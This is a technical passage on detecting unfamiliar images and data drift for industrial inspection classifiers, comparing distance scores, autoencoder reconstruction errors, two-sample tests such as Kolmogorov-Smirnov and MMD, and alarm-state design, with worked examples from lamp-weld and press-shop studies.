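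Suppose two uncorrelated features have mean $(0,0)$ and variances 1 and 0.04, so their standard deviations are 1 and 0.2. The point $(2,0)$ scores $\sqrt{2^2/1} = 2$, while $(0,1)$ scores $\sqrt{1^2/0.04} = 5$. The second point scores higher, even though it is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance, because it lies five standard deviations out in a feature that varies little. On the lamp line, the first feature might measure glare on the metal, which differs from lamp to lamp, and the second the position of the contact fin.

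Correlations matter in the same way. If two features both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the point $(1,1)$ scores about 1.0 and $(1,-1)$ about 4.5. Each value is ordinary by itself, but the training images almost never combine them with opposite signs. A monitor that stored only the variances would give both points 1.4. (Mascha's dissertation prints the formula without the inverse, presumably by mistake, since he describes the result as a number of standard deviations. Without the inverse, the point $(0,1)$ in the first example would score only 0.2.)

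A cheaper score counts how many features are out of range. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, recorded the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each neuron's output over 500 driving images. For a new image, the score is the share of neurons outside

$$[\mu_i - k\sigma_i,\ \mu_i + k\sigma_i],$$

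with $k$ close to 2. Even a familiar image has some neurons outside. With 2,048 normally distributed features and $k = 2$, one would expect about 93, so they compared each score with those of 100 calibration images. The method needs two comparisons per neuron and no covariance matrix. The drawback is that a feature five standard deviations out counts no more than one just past the limit, and the score ignores unusual combinations altogether.

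Nearest-neighbour scores use a library of training vectors. If $f_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest stored vector, the score is

$$d_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \|f - f_{(k)}\|.$$

The nearest-neighbour score uses ordinary distance, but it still reflects the spread of the library. Suppose the library held 5,880 vectors from the example with variances 1 and 0.04. Around $(2,0)$ there would be several hundred vectors per unit of area, so the nearest would typically be about 0.02 away. The nearest to $(0,1)$ would be about 0.4 away, so $(0,1)$ would score as more unusual, as it does with the Mahalanobis distance. With thousands of features, the images fill the space much more thinly and this advantage shrinks. Nearest-neighbour scores are most useful when the familiar images form several separate groups, which a single mean describes badly.

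A single vector for the whole image can obscure a small detail, so methods for finding defects often compute a vector for each small patch and base the image's score on its most unusual patch. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) describes two well-known versions. PaDiM fits a separate mean and covariance matrix for each position in the image, while PatchCore compares each patch with a library of patches from good parts. Because this library can get large, PatchCore keeps only a representative selection. For example, if each lamp image had about 100 patches, the 5,880 training images would yield nearly 600,000 vectors.

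### Features from general-purpose encoders

The vectors can also come from a general-purpose image encoder, a network trained on a very large collection of pictures for no particular inspection task. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared six of these encoders without further training. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, beat the others by a large margin when combined with a nearest-neighbour score. Further training of DINOv2 on the familiar classes made detection worse on three of four test sets. This fits Mascha's concern about what a network discards when it learns to separate known classes. However, that training used photographs of everyday objects, not parts on a production line.

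Factory research on these encoders is mostly about finding defects, not checking whether an image suits an existing classifier. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) cites AnomalyDINO, which scores patches using unmodified DINOv2 features, as evidence that such features can be a strong basis for detecting anomalies. Most other methods it reviews first adapt the encoder to the industrial task. *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes a practical use for such features where a plant has a few images of good parts but no labelled defects. It also warns that the features compare appearance and cannot verify an object's shape or pose without a model or reference of the right geometry.

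An unmodified encoder also makes the monitor easier to maintain. Retraining the classifier does not change the encoder's vectors, so the stored ones remain usable and the plant only has to add vectors for the new training images. However, the line has to run a second network on every image. Because the encoder's vectors do not come from the classifier, the monitor may also raise an alarm over a new background that the classifier ignores, or pass an image that the classifier's own layers represent in an unusual way.

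### How badly an autoencoder redraws the image

An autoencoder trained on lamp images produces something like a lamp weld from any input, even random noise, so an unfamiliar image differs clearly from its redrawn version. The simplest measure of the difference is the mean squared error,

$$d_{\text{MSE}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ is the redrawn value of pixel $i$. The structural similarity index (SSIM) instead compares small windows of the two pictures. For a window $a$ in the original and the matching window $b$ in the redrawn image,

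$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1}{\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{ab} + c_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a window's mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance between the two windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that stabilise the fractions. The first fraction compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. Identical windows give 1, so one minus the average similarity over all windows can serve as the distance score.

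Mean squared error and SSIM can rank the same faults in opposite order. Suppose a scratch on smooth grey metal is 40 pixels long, one pixel wide and 50 brightness levels (out of 255) away from the metal around it. If the autoencoder redraws the metal without the scratch, the mean squared error over a lamp image is $40 \times 50^2 / 22{,}560 \approx 4.4$. Brightening every pixel by 3 levels, which nobody would notice, gives an error of 9 if the autoencoder redraws the usual brightness. With windows of 11 by 11 pixels and the usual constants, 1 − SSIM is about 0.02 for the scratch and 0.0004 for the brightening.

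Mascha preferred SSIM for industrial images, where small details often matter more than large features, and reported better performance with it. But a monitor based on SSIM alone may miss a slowly dimming lamp, which a simple brightness measure would detect easily.

The size of the compressed code also matters. If the code is too small, the autoencoder redraws even familiar images badly. If it is too large for the variety in the images, the autoencoder can redraw unfamiliar ones accurately too, and the scores no longer separate the two groups.

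A plain autoencoder learns independently of the classifier, so the two may rely on different details. Mascha's alternative, the classification-coupled autoencoder, reuses the classifier's layers as the encoder. He trained the classifier and froze its parameters so that later training could not change its classifications. He then added a layer that compresses the classifier's features into a short code, and trained a decoder that mirrors the classifier's structure to reconstruct the image from that code.

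His two accounts differ on the benefit. The 2023 paper reports that the coupled version saves training time and memory but otherwise does not improve on a separate autoencoder. The dissertation calls the coupled version a significant improvement. In its results for the lamp images, the gain was in fewer false alarms. Both versions flagged every image from the second camera, but the coupled one passed 96% of new images of the familiar kind, compared with 76% for the separate one.

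Another variant computes the Mahalanobis distance on the autoencoder's code instead of comparing the image with its reconstruction. After training, it needs only the encoder, so it takes less computation per image. But operators have no reconstruction to inspect unless the decoder also runs.

### Eight scores on the lamp line

Mascha compared eight scores on the lamp images. With each limit set at the usual 97%, he measured how many new familiar images each score passed and how many images from the second camera it flagged. Each detection figure in the table is the median of five training runs.

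He also simulated drift by shifting, rotating and brightening or darkening the test images. He drew 200 random settings, with typical shifts of 5% of the image size, rotations of 9 degrees and brightness changes of 13 levels, and averaged the scores of 1,000 images for each setting. The fifth column gives the correlation between the average score and the size of the disturbance. The last column shows how well the average separated settings that lowered the classifier's accuracy from those that did not.

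| Score | Familiar images passed | Second camera flagged | AUROC, second camera | Correlation with drift | AUROC, lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's output | 98% | 54% | 66 | 0.36 | 86 |
| Ratio of neighbour distances, classifier features | 97% | 2% | 94 | 0.07 | 48 |
| Mahalanobis, classifier features | 25% | 90% | 74 | 0.56 | 82 |
| Principal component analysis, redrawing error | 97% | 99.8% | 99.8 | 0.61 | 84 |
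| Autoencoder, redrawing error | 76% | 100% | 100 | 0.62 | 69 |
| Coupled autoencoder, redrawing error | 96% | 100% | 99.7 | 0.67 | 67 |
| Mahalanobis, autoencoder code | 97% | 100% | 100 | 0.72 | 79 |
| Mahalanobis, coupled autoencoder code | 97% | 21% | 86 | 0.51 | 86 |

AUROC alone is a poor guide because it summarises performance across every possible threshold, but a plant uses only one. The ratio of neighbour distances had an AUROC of 94, yet it flagged only one unfamiliar image in 40 at the 97% limit.

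Mascha recommends the Mahalanobis distance on the code of a separate autoencoder. The same distance did much worse on the coupled version's code, which he attributes to its encoder being almost identical to the classifier. But the redrawing error worked better than the Mahalanobis distance when he tried to adjust the camera automatically by searching for the settings with the lowest score, probably because the error changed more smoothly.

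The second camera was an easy test, however. Its light and angle differ so much from the first camera's that even principal component analysis, which long predates deep learning, flagged nearly all its images. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the methods would detect a new defect photographed by the usual camera. Mascha's other dataset is closer to that case. He trained on the handwritten digits 3 to 9 and used 0, 1 and 2 as unfamiliar images, and the ranking of the methods changed completely. The Mahalanobis distance on classifier features flagged 65% of the new digits, principal component analysis 18%, and the plain autoencoder 2%. Mascha explains that digits are simple enough for an autoencoder to reconstruct even those it wasn't trained on. He did not test the Mahalanobis distance on the autoencoder's code there, so his recommendation is based only on the welds. Overfitting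 probably contributed to the poor result for classifier features on the welds, so that result is not conclusive either.

The methods also rank differently in the last two columns of the table. The reconstruction errors of both autoencoders followed the size of the disturbance fairly well but were among the weakest signs of lost accuracy. The classifier's output followed the disturbance poorly but was among the better signs of lost accuracy. Some of these differences may be chance, because the standard deviations between runs in the last column were up to 18 points for the two reconstruction errors and 13 for the classifier's output. The Mahalanobis distance on the separate autoencoder's code varied by only 3 points, which is a better reason to choose it than its median.

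### Two scores in one design

*Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (Zanon Diaz, Siogkas and Corcoran, 2025) uses one autoencoder for both inspection and long-term monitoring. The system inspects seals on sterile packaging for medical devices, where defects are rare and regulators expect documented thresholds. Software crops the image to the region around the seal, and the autoencoder, trained only on good seals, reconstructs the crop. The system then compares the crop with its reconstruction, using a multi-scale variant of SSIM, to decide whether the seal is defective. For long-term monitoring, a server computes the Mahalanobis distance on 500 features picked at random from the autoencoder's internal values.

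The SSIM half therefore acts as a classifier, and only the Mahalanobis half is a monitor in the usual sense. They trained the autoencoder with mean squared error and used SSIM only for scoring, because they expected that training with SSIM would make it reconstruct defects too well. Mascha trained with SSIM. Neither study compares the two training losses directly, but the risk is probably smaller for Mascha, whose monitor does not have to find every defect.

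The SSIM check labelled 93.1% of the test images correctly with a threshold chosen using known defects. With a threshold set two standard deviations above the mean score of good seals, it found 98.3% of the defects, but its overall accuracy fell to 90.3%. That threshold should reject about 2% of good seals, but judging by the published figures, it rejected about 18%. This could happen if the threshold was calculated from the scores of the same images used for training.

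The results for the Mahalanobis half are less clear. The paper gives its accuracy as 87.5% in one table, 72.2% in another and 83.6% in the text. With the threshold based on good seals, it found every defect but also flagged about two-thirds of the good seals. On a public set of zipper images, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on good items and its accuracy on defective ones, was 55%, barely above chance. The zipper training set had only 240 images for 500 features, too few to invert the covariance matrix in the ordinary way. Zanon Diaz and colleagues argue that the score's sensitivity to small variations makes it suitable for detecting drift, but all these figures concern defective items, and the paper reports no test with a changed light or camera.

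Splitting the work between the station and the server is still practical. The station needs about 50 milliseconds per region on a single graphics card, and sends the server 2 kilobytes of features per part instead of a 20-megapixel picture. For 500 stations each taking one picture a minute over two shifts, the estimated traffic is 27 gigabytes a month instead of 275 terabytes.

### Defocus, a scratch and a turned part

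Suppose one image from the lamp line is slightly out of focus, another shows a hairline scratch, and a third shows the lamp three degrees off its usual angle. The average brightness of each image is almost normal. These scores would respond differently to the three small faults.

The Laplacian is the easiest way to detect slight defocus. At a sharp edge between dark and bright metal, averaging each pixel with its neighbours on either side divides the edge's contribution to the Laplacian's variance by nine, while brightness stays the same and contrast hardly changes. Monitors based on feature vectors may miss slight defocus. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested monitors on images for landing aircraft. At the mildest of three levels of defocus, an out-of-distribution monitor removed only about 30% of the hazard. At the two stronger levels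 it removed all of it, apparently by rejecting every image. An autoencoder can be misleading because the images it redraws are often slightly soft. A slightly blurred input may then match its redrawn version better than a sharp one would, and get a lower score.

Detecting the hairline scratch requires a local score. The 40-pixel scratch in the earlier calculation changes the mean brightness by only 0.09 levels, which is too little to detect. A 50-layer ResNet reduces a lamp image to a grid of about 24 positions and averages them into one feature vector, so a change at one position shrinks to about a twenty-fourth of its size. Patch features avoid this averaging. An autoencoder can also work if it leaves the scratch out of its reconstruction, especially if the monitor scores the image by its largest local error instead of the average. However, if the classifier was trained on scratched parts,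 the scratch is a known defect and the monitor should let the image through.

Turning the lamp by three degrees barely changes the image's brightness, histogram or sharpness, but it moves the left and right ends of the picture by about five pixels, enough to misalign most edges. An autoencoder trained on upright lamps will probably reconstruct the lamp nearer its usual angle, which produces a large error. Mascha found that the reconstruction error rose smoothly as he shifted a lamp image away from its normal position, though he did not plot rotation separately. Among patch methods, PaDiM should react to the rotation because it compares each patch with what normally appears at that position. PatchCore may not, since it can match a displaced patch with a similar one from elsewhere.

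No single score handles all three faults well. A sharpness measure adds almost no computation to an autoencoder or a patch library, and it detects the fault they are most likely to miss. Each score needs its own limit, though, and if each limit flags 3% of familiar images, two scores together can flag up to 6%.

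## Testing a batch of images for drift

A change too small to detect in one image can be obvious across several hundred. Suppose again that lamp images have a mean brightness of 110 with a standard deviation of 4. If the light dims by one level, each image shifts by a quarter of a standard deviation, too little for any workable specification limit to catch. But the average brightness of 400 independent images has a standard deviation of only $4/\sqrt{400} = 0.2$, so the same shift moves the average by five standard deviations.

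The brightness check works because somebody anticipated that brightness might change. To find unanticipated changes, engineers use a two-sample test, which compares a whole batch with a set of reference images. The test starts from the assumption that the distribution $P$ behind the reference images equals the distribution $Q$ behind the batch, meaning the same kinds of image in the same proportions. It measures how much the two sets differ and returns a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the assumption is true. At the usual 5% level, the monitor raises a drift alarm when the p-value is below 0.05. About one drift-free batch in twenty then causes a false alarm, so a plant that tests every hour will get false alarms often.

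A batch may have drifted even when the p-value is above 0.05, because a small batch may contain too little evidence to show the change. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) points out that no test can guarantee its performance at a fixed sample size without assumptions about the distributions.

A simpler check plots each batch's average distance score on a control chart, but it can miss changes that don't affect the average. If a faulty camera repeatedly sent the same ordinary picture, the average score would look normal, but a two-sample test would detect the lack of variety.

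### Reducing the images

Two-sample tests work poorly on raw pixels because each image has so many. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) therefore reduced each image to a short list of numbers and tested those instead. Using images of handwritten digits and small photographs of objects, they compared several reductions, including principal component analysis, random projections, autoencoders and the output scores of a classifier.

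They fitted the reductions on training images but compared the incoming images with held-out ones. A plant can use its calibration images as the held-out set.

### One feature at a time

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the values of a single feature. Let $F_P(z)$ be the share of reference images whose value is $z$ or less, and $F_Q(z)$ the same share for the batch. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

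$$D = \sup_z |F_P(z) - F_Q(z)|.$$

With $n$ reference images and $m$ images in the batch, the gap is significant at level $\alpha$ if, approximately,

$$D > \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\alpha}}\,\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}.$$

With 5,000 reference images, a batch of 600 and a 5% significance level, the limit is about 0.06. If half the reference images have a value below some point, the batch reaches the limit at that point when at least 56% or at most 44% of its images fall below it.

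A feature vector with 2,048 entries requires 2,048 such tests. At the 5% level, about 102 of them would come out significant on a batch without any drift. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, $K$:

$$\frac{\alpha}{K} = \frac{0.05}{2{,}048} \approx 0.000024.$$

The monitor raises an alarm only if at least one feature has a p-value below 0.000024. Each test causes a false alarm with probability at most $\alpha/K$, so the probability of any false alarm in the batch is at most $\alpha$, even if the features are correlated.

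The correction divides the significance level by 2,048, which makes the test less sensitive, but the required gap less than doubles. It rises from 0.06 to 0.10 for a batch of 600 images, and from 0.19 to 0.34 for a batch of 50.

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* that testing features separately cannot detect a change in their correlations. If two features that used to rise together start moving in opposite directions, while each keeps its usual range, no single KS test will detect the change.

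A single unsuitable feature can also cause false alarms. Pullu and colleagues tried the method on 137.5 million rows of data from an online shop, and it raised an alarm every time, with or without drift. They blame columns that resembled identification numbers, whose values always differed between the two samples. In a factory, a date stamp on the part could have the same effect if a feature responded to it.

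### All features together

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole feature vectors. It needs a kernel, a function that measures how similar two vectors are. The usual choice,

$$k(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/\sigma},$$

is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and engineers usually derive it from the median distance between the images. With $x_i$ for the reference vectors and $y_j$ for those of the batch, the estimate is

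$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j).$$

This is the average similarity within the reference, plus the average similarity within the batch, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If both within-set averages are 0.60 and the average between the sets is 0.55, the result is 0.10. Without drift, it should be close to zero and can be slightly negative. Gretton and colleagues show that with a suitable kernel, such as the one above, the true value is zero only if the two distributions are identical. MMD can therefore detect changed correlations.

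A permutation test turns the estimate into a p-value. The software pools the reference and the batch, picks $m$ images at random to act as the batch, and recomputes the estimate. It repeats this several hundred times. If the real batch differs from the reference no more than the random batches do, there is no evidence of drift. The p-value is the share of random batches whose estimate is at least as high as the real batch's.

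Images of the same part must stay together in the shuffling. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) shuffled whole mammography examinations of four images each, because shuffling single images would have produced too many false alarms. A station that photographs each weld from four sides would need the same precaution.

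The computation grows with the square of the number of images. For 5,000 reference images and a batch of 600, the software must compute about 31 million similarities, though it can reuse them for every shuffle. Rabanser and colleagues stopped at 1,000 incoming images because of this growth.

MMD can also overlook a change confined to one feature. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) shifted people's ages by up to 20 years in a table of census data with 14 features. KS tests detected the largest shift on up to 90% of days, while MMD with default settings detected almost nothing. This may be partly because the kernel adds up squared differences over all features, so a column with values in the tens of thousands can outweigh age. Feature vectors from a neural network are more uniform in scale, but scaling them first is still sensible.

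Neither the KS test nor MMD is clearly better on images. In *Failing Loudly*, the best combination using KS tests detected 70% of the simulated changes with 1,000 incoming images, and the best using MMD detected 61%. Pullu and colleagues repeated these experiments and got detection rates within 3 to 5 percentage points of the originals on average.

### Testing the classifier's outputs

The combination that reached 70% used the classifier's own output scores as the reduction. This method, black-box shift detection, comes from Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. They give the example of a model that detects pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients' chest X-rays for months, then in 5% during one week in January. Since the model is the same, the change must come from the patients or the images.

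They prove that, under three conditions, the distribution of the outputs changes exactly when the mix of classes does. Images within each class must look the same as before, the training data must include every class, and the classifier must be able to tell the classes apart. The same reasoning gives an estimate of the new mix. Mascha's lamp classifier rejected 0.1% of good lamps and 94.4% of defective ones, so if the share of defective lamps is $\pi$, the share it rejects is

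$$r = 0.001(1-\pi) + 0.944\pi, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \pi = \frac{r - 0.001}{0.943}.$$

If the classifier rejected 5% of a large batch, about 5.2% of the lamps would be defective. But if glare was causing it to reject good lamps, the condition that the images are unchanged would not hold, and the estimate would be wrong.

Outputs are a less reliable sign of a changed camera than features. Roschewitz and colleagues changed the mix of scanners in sets of 250 mammography examinations. Testing the outputs detected 25% of these changes, while testing features with MMD detected at least 80%, unless the features came from an untrained network. Outputs did better than features at detecting changes in the share of patients with a disease. This makes sense, because a classifier's output keeps only what matters for its task. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend running both tests and applying the Bonferroni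 correction to all the p-values together.

### The press-shop study

Researchers at the car maker Audi and Fraunhofer IAO, a German institute for industrial engineering, tried these methods in a press shop, where machines stamp sheet metal into car parts. *Implementation and Validation of non-semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jin, Schniertshauer and colleagues, 2023) describes their tests on 6,131 photographs from three types of camera, 3,345 of normal parts and 2,786 of faulty ones. A classifier for these parts had reached an F1 score of up to 98%. The researchers usually used 80% of the photographs as the reference and the remaining 20% as the incoming images.

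The study reduced the images to one of four representations: 2,048 features from an untrained ResNet, features from the trained network, the classifier's output scores, or only its predicted labels. It tested each representation with both Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) tests and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which gave eight combinations.

In the first experiment, the incoming images were a random fifth of the collection, so there was no drift. All eight p-values were above 0.05, as they should be. The KS tests gave 1.00 with three of the reductions and 0.10 with the fourth, the untrained network, while MMD gave between 0.12 and 0.77. Jin and colleagues expected a good test to return a value close to 1 and concluded that KS was better than MMD.

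That conclusion is wrong. When there is no drift, a well-calibrated test produces every p-value between 0 and 1 equally often, so 0.5 is as good a result as 1. A test that always returned 1 would rank first here, even though it could never detect drift. The values of 1.00 may come from the Bonferroni correction, which software often applies by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests and capping the result at 1. A fair comparison would run each test on many drift-free batches and count the false alarms.

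The second experiment added six simulated camera faults to the incoming images: salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels), Gaussian blur, motion blur, random noise, underexposure and overexposure. Of the 48 p-values, 47 were below 0.05. The exception was MMD on the classifier's output scores, which missed overexposure (p = 0.40).

They then varied the number of incoming images, using KS tests on the output scores. Gaussian blur and random noise gave p-values of 0 from 50 images upwards. The other four faults needed more:

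| Images in the batch | Salt-and-pepper noise | Motion blur | Underexposure | Overexposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| 600 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

Jin and colleagues concluded that a plant needs at least 600 images per round, which take an hour to collect at ten parts a minute. This figure is only a rough guide because a single result can depend heavily on which images are in the batch. The p-value for underexposure, for example, rose from 0.09 to 0.57 when the batch doubled from 100 to 200 images. Running the test on many batches of each size would give a detection rate. The 600-image figure also applies only to tests on output scores. A test on features might need fewer images if Roschewitz and colleagues'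 finding about scanners carries over to factory cameras.

The other weakness is that the faults were simulated. Specialists from the plant helped to adjust the simulation until, according to the paper, nobody could tell simulated faults from real ones. A simulated fault that looks real to a person may still affect a neural network differently, or differ in frequency or severity from faults on the line. The simulated disturbances in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, for example, did much more damage than the real changes, although on different datasets. A loose cable or a failing flash may also affect only some of the pictures.

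### Class shares and a new camera

The third press-shop experiment simulated a machine that suddenly produces only faulty parts. Jin and colleagues removed all images of normal parts from the incoming data, and all eight combinations returned a p-value of 0.

The test was an easy one, because the share of faulty parts rose from 45% to 100%. Realistic changes are much smaller. If the share of one kind of part changes from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_1$ and the images of each kind stay the same, then for any feature

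$$F_Q(z) - F_P(z) = (\pi_1 - \pi_0)\,\bigl(F_{\text{defect}}(z) - F_{\text{good}}(z)\bigr),$$

so the true gap cannot exceed the change in the share. A tenfold rise in defects from 0.1% to 1% produces a gap of at most 0.009, far below the 0.06 that a KS test needs with 600 images. Counting the rejected parts would work better. At the lamp classifier's error rates, the number of rejects in a batch of 600 would rise from about one to about six.

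The mix of good and faulty parts in the reference causes a more serious problem. In the press-shop collection, 45% of the parts were faulty because the developers wanted enough examples for training. According to the paper, this share does not reflect actual production. Almost every part is normally good, so the share of faulty parts in an ordinary batch would differ from the reference by about 45 percentage points. The test would raise an alarm on every normal batch, even one of 50 images. A plant would first have to draw reference images in the proportions that the line produces.

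In the last experiment, the reference contained only images from two types of camera, and the incoming images came from the third. All eight combinations again returned 0. This is the study's only test with a real change in how the pictures were taken, so it is the most convincing positive result. But a different type of camera is a large change, and the result does not show that the tests would detect a lens slowly going out of focus.

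### How detection grows with batch size

*Failing Loudly* gives a better idea of how detection depends on the number of images, because its figures are averages over several kinds of change and five random splits of the data. The table shows how often KS tests on a classifier's output scores detected changes of three strengths.

| Change | 20 images | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
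|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 36% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 21% | 38% | 57% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 54% | 82% | 92% | 96% | 100% |

The batch size needed depends on how large the change is and what share of the images it affects. Twenty images were enough to detect a large change about half the time, while small changes needed 10,000. In batches of 500, the tests detected 82% of the changes that affected every image, but only 44% of those that affected one image in ten. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that checking images one by one may work better when a change affects few of them. If a flash fails on every tenth part, checking each image against the specification limit may therefore detect the fault sooner than a batch test.

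In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) found the same general pattern with much smaller batches. They trained three classifiers on one collection of aerial and satellite scenes and used images from two other collections as drifted input, which lowered the accuracy of one classifier from 98% to 84%. They then tested batches of 16, 32 and 64 images with methods from two open-source monitoring programs, Alibi-Detect and NannyML.

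Detection rates generally rose with batch size, but the size of the increase depended on the method, the classifier and the collection. The Cramér-von Mises test, which is similar to KS but uses the gaps along the whole curve instead of only the largest, had high detection rates even with 16 images. A test based on the Hellinger distance, which compares histograms, rarely detected the change in small batches. The detection rates cover only drifted batches, so they do not measure how many false alarms each method would cause.

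Aerial scenes from separate collections differ much more than two batches from a fixed factory camera, so 16 images are unlikely to be enough for a plant. The variation between methods is more useful to a factory, because it suggests that the press shop's figure of 600 would change with another classifier or test, and that each plant has to measure its own.

### A batch of good images that raises an alarm

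Suppose a press shop makes left and right doors in equal numbers, and the reference set has the same mix. If the plant makes only left doors for a morning, a two-sample test will raise an alarm even though the images are sharp and correctly lit, the doors are sound, and the classifier labels them all correctly. If some feature separates left doors from right ones, the gap between the batch and the reference on that feature is 0.5, five times the gap needed to trigger the test on 2,048 features with 600 images. A batch with 61% left doors could be enough to trigger it.

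The alarm is correct by the test's definition, because the starting assumption was that the batch and the reference come from the same distribution, and they do not. The test does not measure whether the images are good enough for the classifier.

Unplanned differences can have the same effect. Rabanser and colleagues compared the official training and test images of a well-known collection of handwritten digits. Researchers had generally treated the two sets as samples from one source, but the test found a significant difference between them. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right than those in the test set, which did not matter much to the classifier.

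Production batches are especially prone to such alarms because consecutive parts share a shift, a metal delivery and a time of day. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) describes a camera whose training images cover day and night. Every batch taken at night differs from that full set, so an ordinary test would raise alarms throughout the night. The drift-free experiment in the press shop avoided this problem by mixing all the images at random, so it probably understates how often the tests would raise alarms on consecutive parts.

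Lowering the test's sensitivity would reduce these alarms but also hide real faults. If the production order records which door each picture shows, the monitor can instead compare left doors only with left doors. For mixed batches, it can draw reference images in the same proportions as the batch.

Cobb and Van Looveren developed a version of MMD for more complicated permitted changes. The user specifies a context, such as the time of day or the product type, and the test gives weight only to comparisons between images with similar contexts. In experiments on photographs of everyday objects in six broad groups, the test did not raise extra false alarms when a batch contained only some of the groups. It also detected changes within one or two groups more reliably than ordinary MMD, because harmless differences between the groups no longer obscured those changes.

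Roschewitz and colleagues use a similar idea to find out why an alarm occurred. Their software estimates the new share of each class from the classifier's outputs and resamples the reference set to match. If the difference in features disappears, the class mix caused the alarm; otherwise, the images themselves have changed. This could help a plant decide whether to check the press or the camera first.

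These methods need reference images for every permitted case, so they cannot help with a door that the plant has only just introduced.

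## Alarm states and the response to each

An alarm state pairs a condition with a required response. For example, if the average distance score of the last 50 images exceeds its limit, an operator must inspect the lens and the light before production continues. If the plant does not define the response in advance, each operator has to invent one, and after a few harmless alarms, operators will probably acknowledge the message and carry on.

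Many monitoring methods do not specify how to respond to an alarm. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, divides monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. A method may cover only some of these and leave the rest to operators or other software. The press-shop tests, for instance, ended at detection, and an operator cannot tell from a p-value of 0.01 whether to clean the lens or call the metal supplier.

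### Flags, verdicts and warnings

The simplest scheme is a yes/no flag for each image, as in HALCON. It suits a plant that only wants to set odd parts aside. But it treats each flag as a separate event, so it doesn't link fifty flags in an hour to a common cause such as a failing light.

*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) uses three verdicts: accept, reject and uncertain. For each class, the method draws boxes around the feature vectors of training images that the network labelled correctly, and separate boxes around those of images that it wrongly assigned to the class. Each box contains the points between a minimum and a maximum value for each feature. The monitor checks each new image's feature vector against the boxes for its predicted class. It accepts the label if the vector lies only in a box of correct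 images, and returns "uncertain" if the vector lies in boxes of both kinds. Otherwise it rejects the label, though the part itself may be good.

Their worked example has two features. The correctly labelled images lie at (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71), and the wrongly labelled ones at (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381). A single box around the four correct images would also enclose the two wrong ones, so a new image at (0.3, 0.3) would be uncertain. If an engineer splits the correct images into two clusters and draws a small box around each, the monitor rejects that image's label.

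An "uncertain" verdict can mean that the boxes are too coarse or that the classifier cannot separate the classes. In tests on handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images, making the boxes small enough almost eliminated this verdict. The verdict was more useful for tuning the monitor than for running it. The boxes built from misclassified images also rested on little evidence, because the network labelled 99.76% of its 60,000 training images correctly, leaving only 144 errors, or about 14 per class. Wu and colleagues leave the response to abnormal inputs for future research, so a plant would have to decide for itself what to do with an uncertain part.

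The drift detection method, which Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004) introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection*, attaches a response to each state. It follows the classifier's error rate. If the rate after $i$ images is $p_i$, its standard deviation is

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}.$$

The software records the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the moment when $p_i + s_i$ was lowest. The state is normal until $p_i + s_i$ reaches $p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$, when it changes to warning. It changes to drift at $p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$. During a warning, the software stores new examples, and if the state changes to drift, it trains a new model on those examples alone. If the error rate falls back before then, Gama and colleagues treat the warning as a false alarm and keep the old model.

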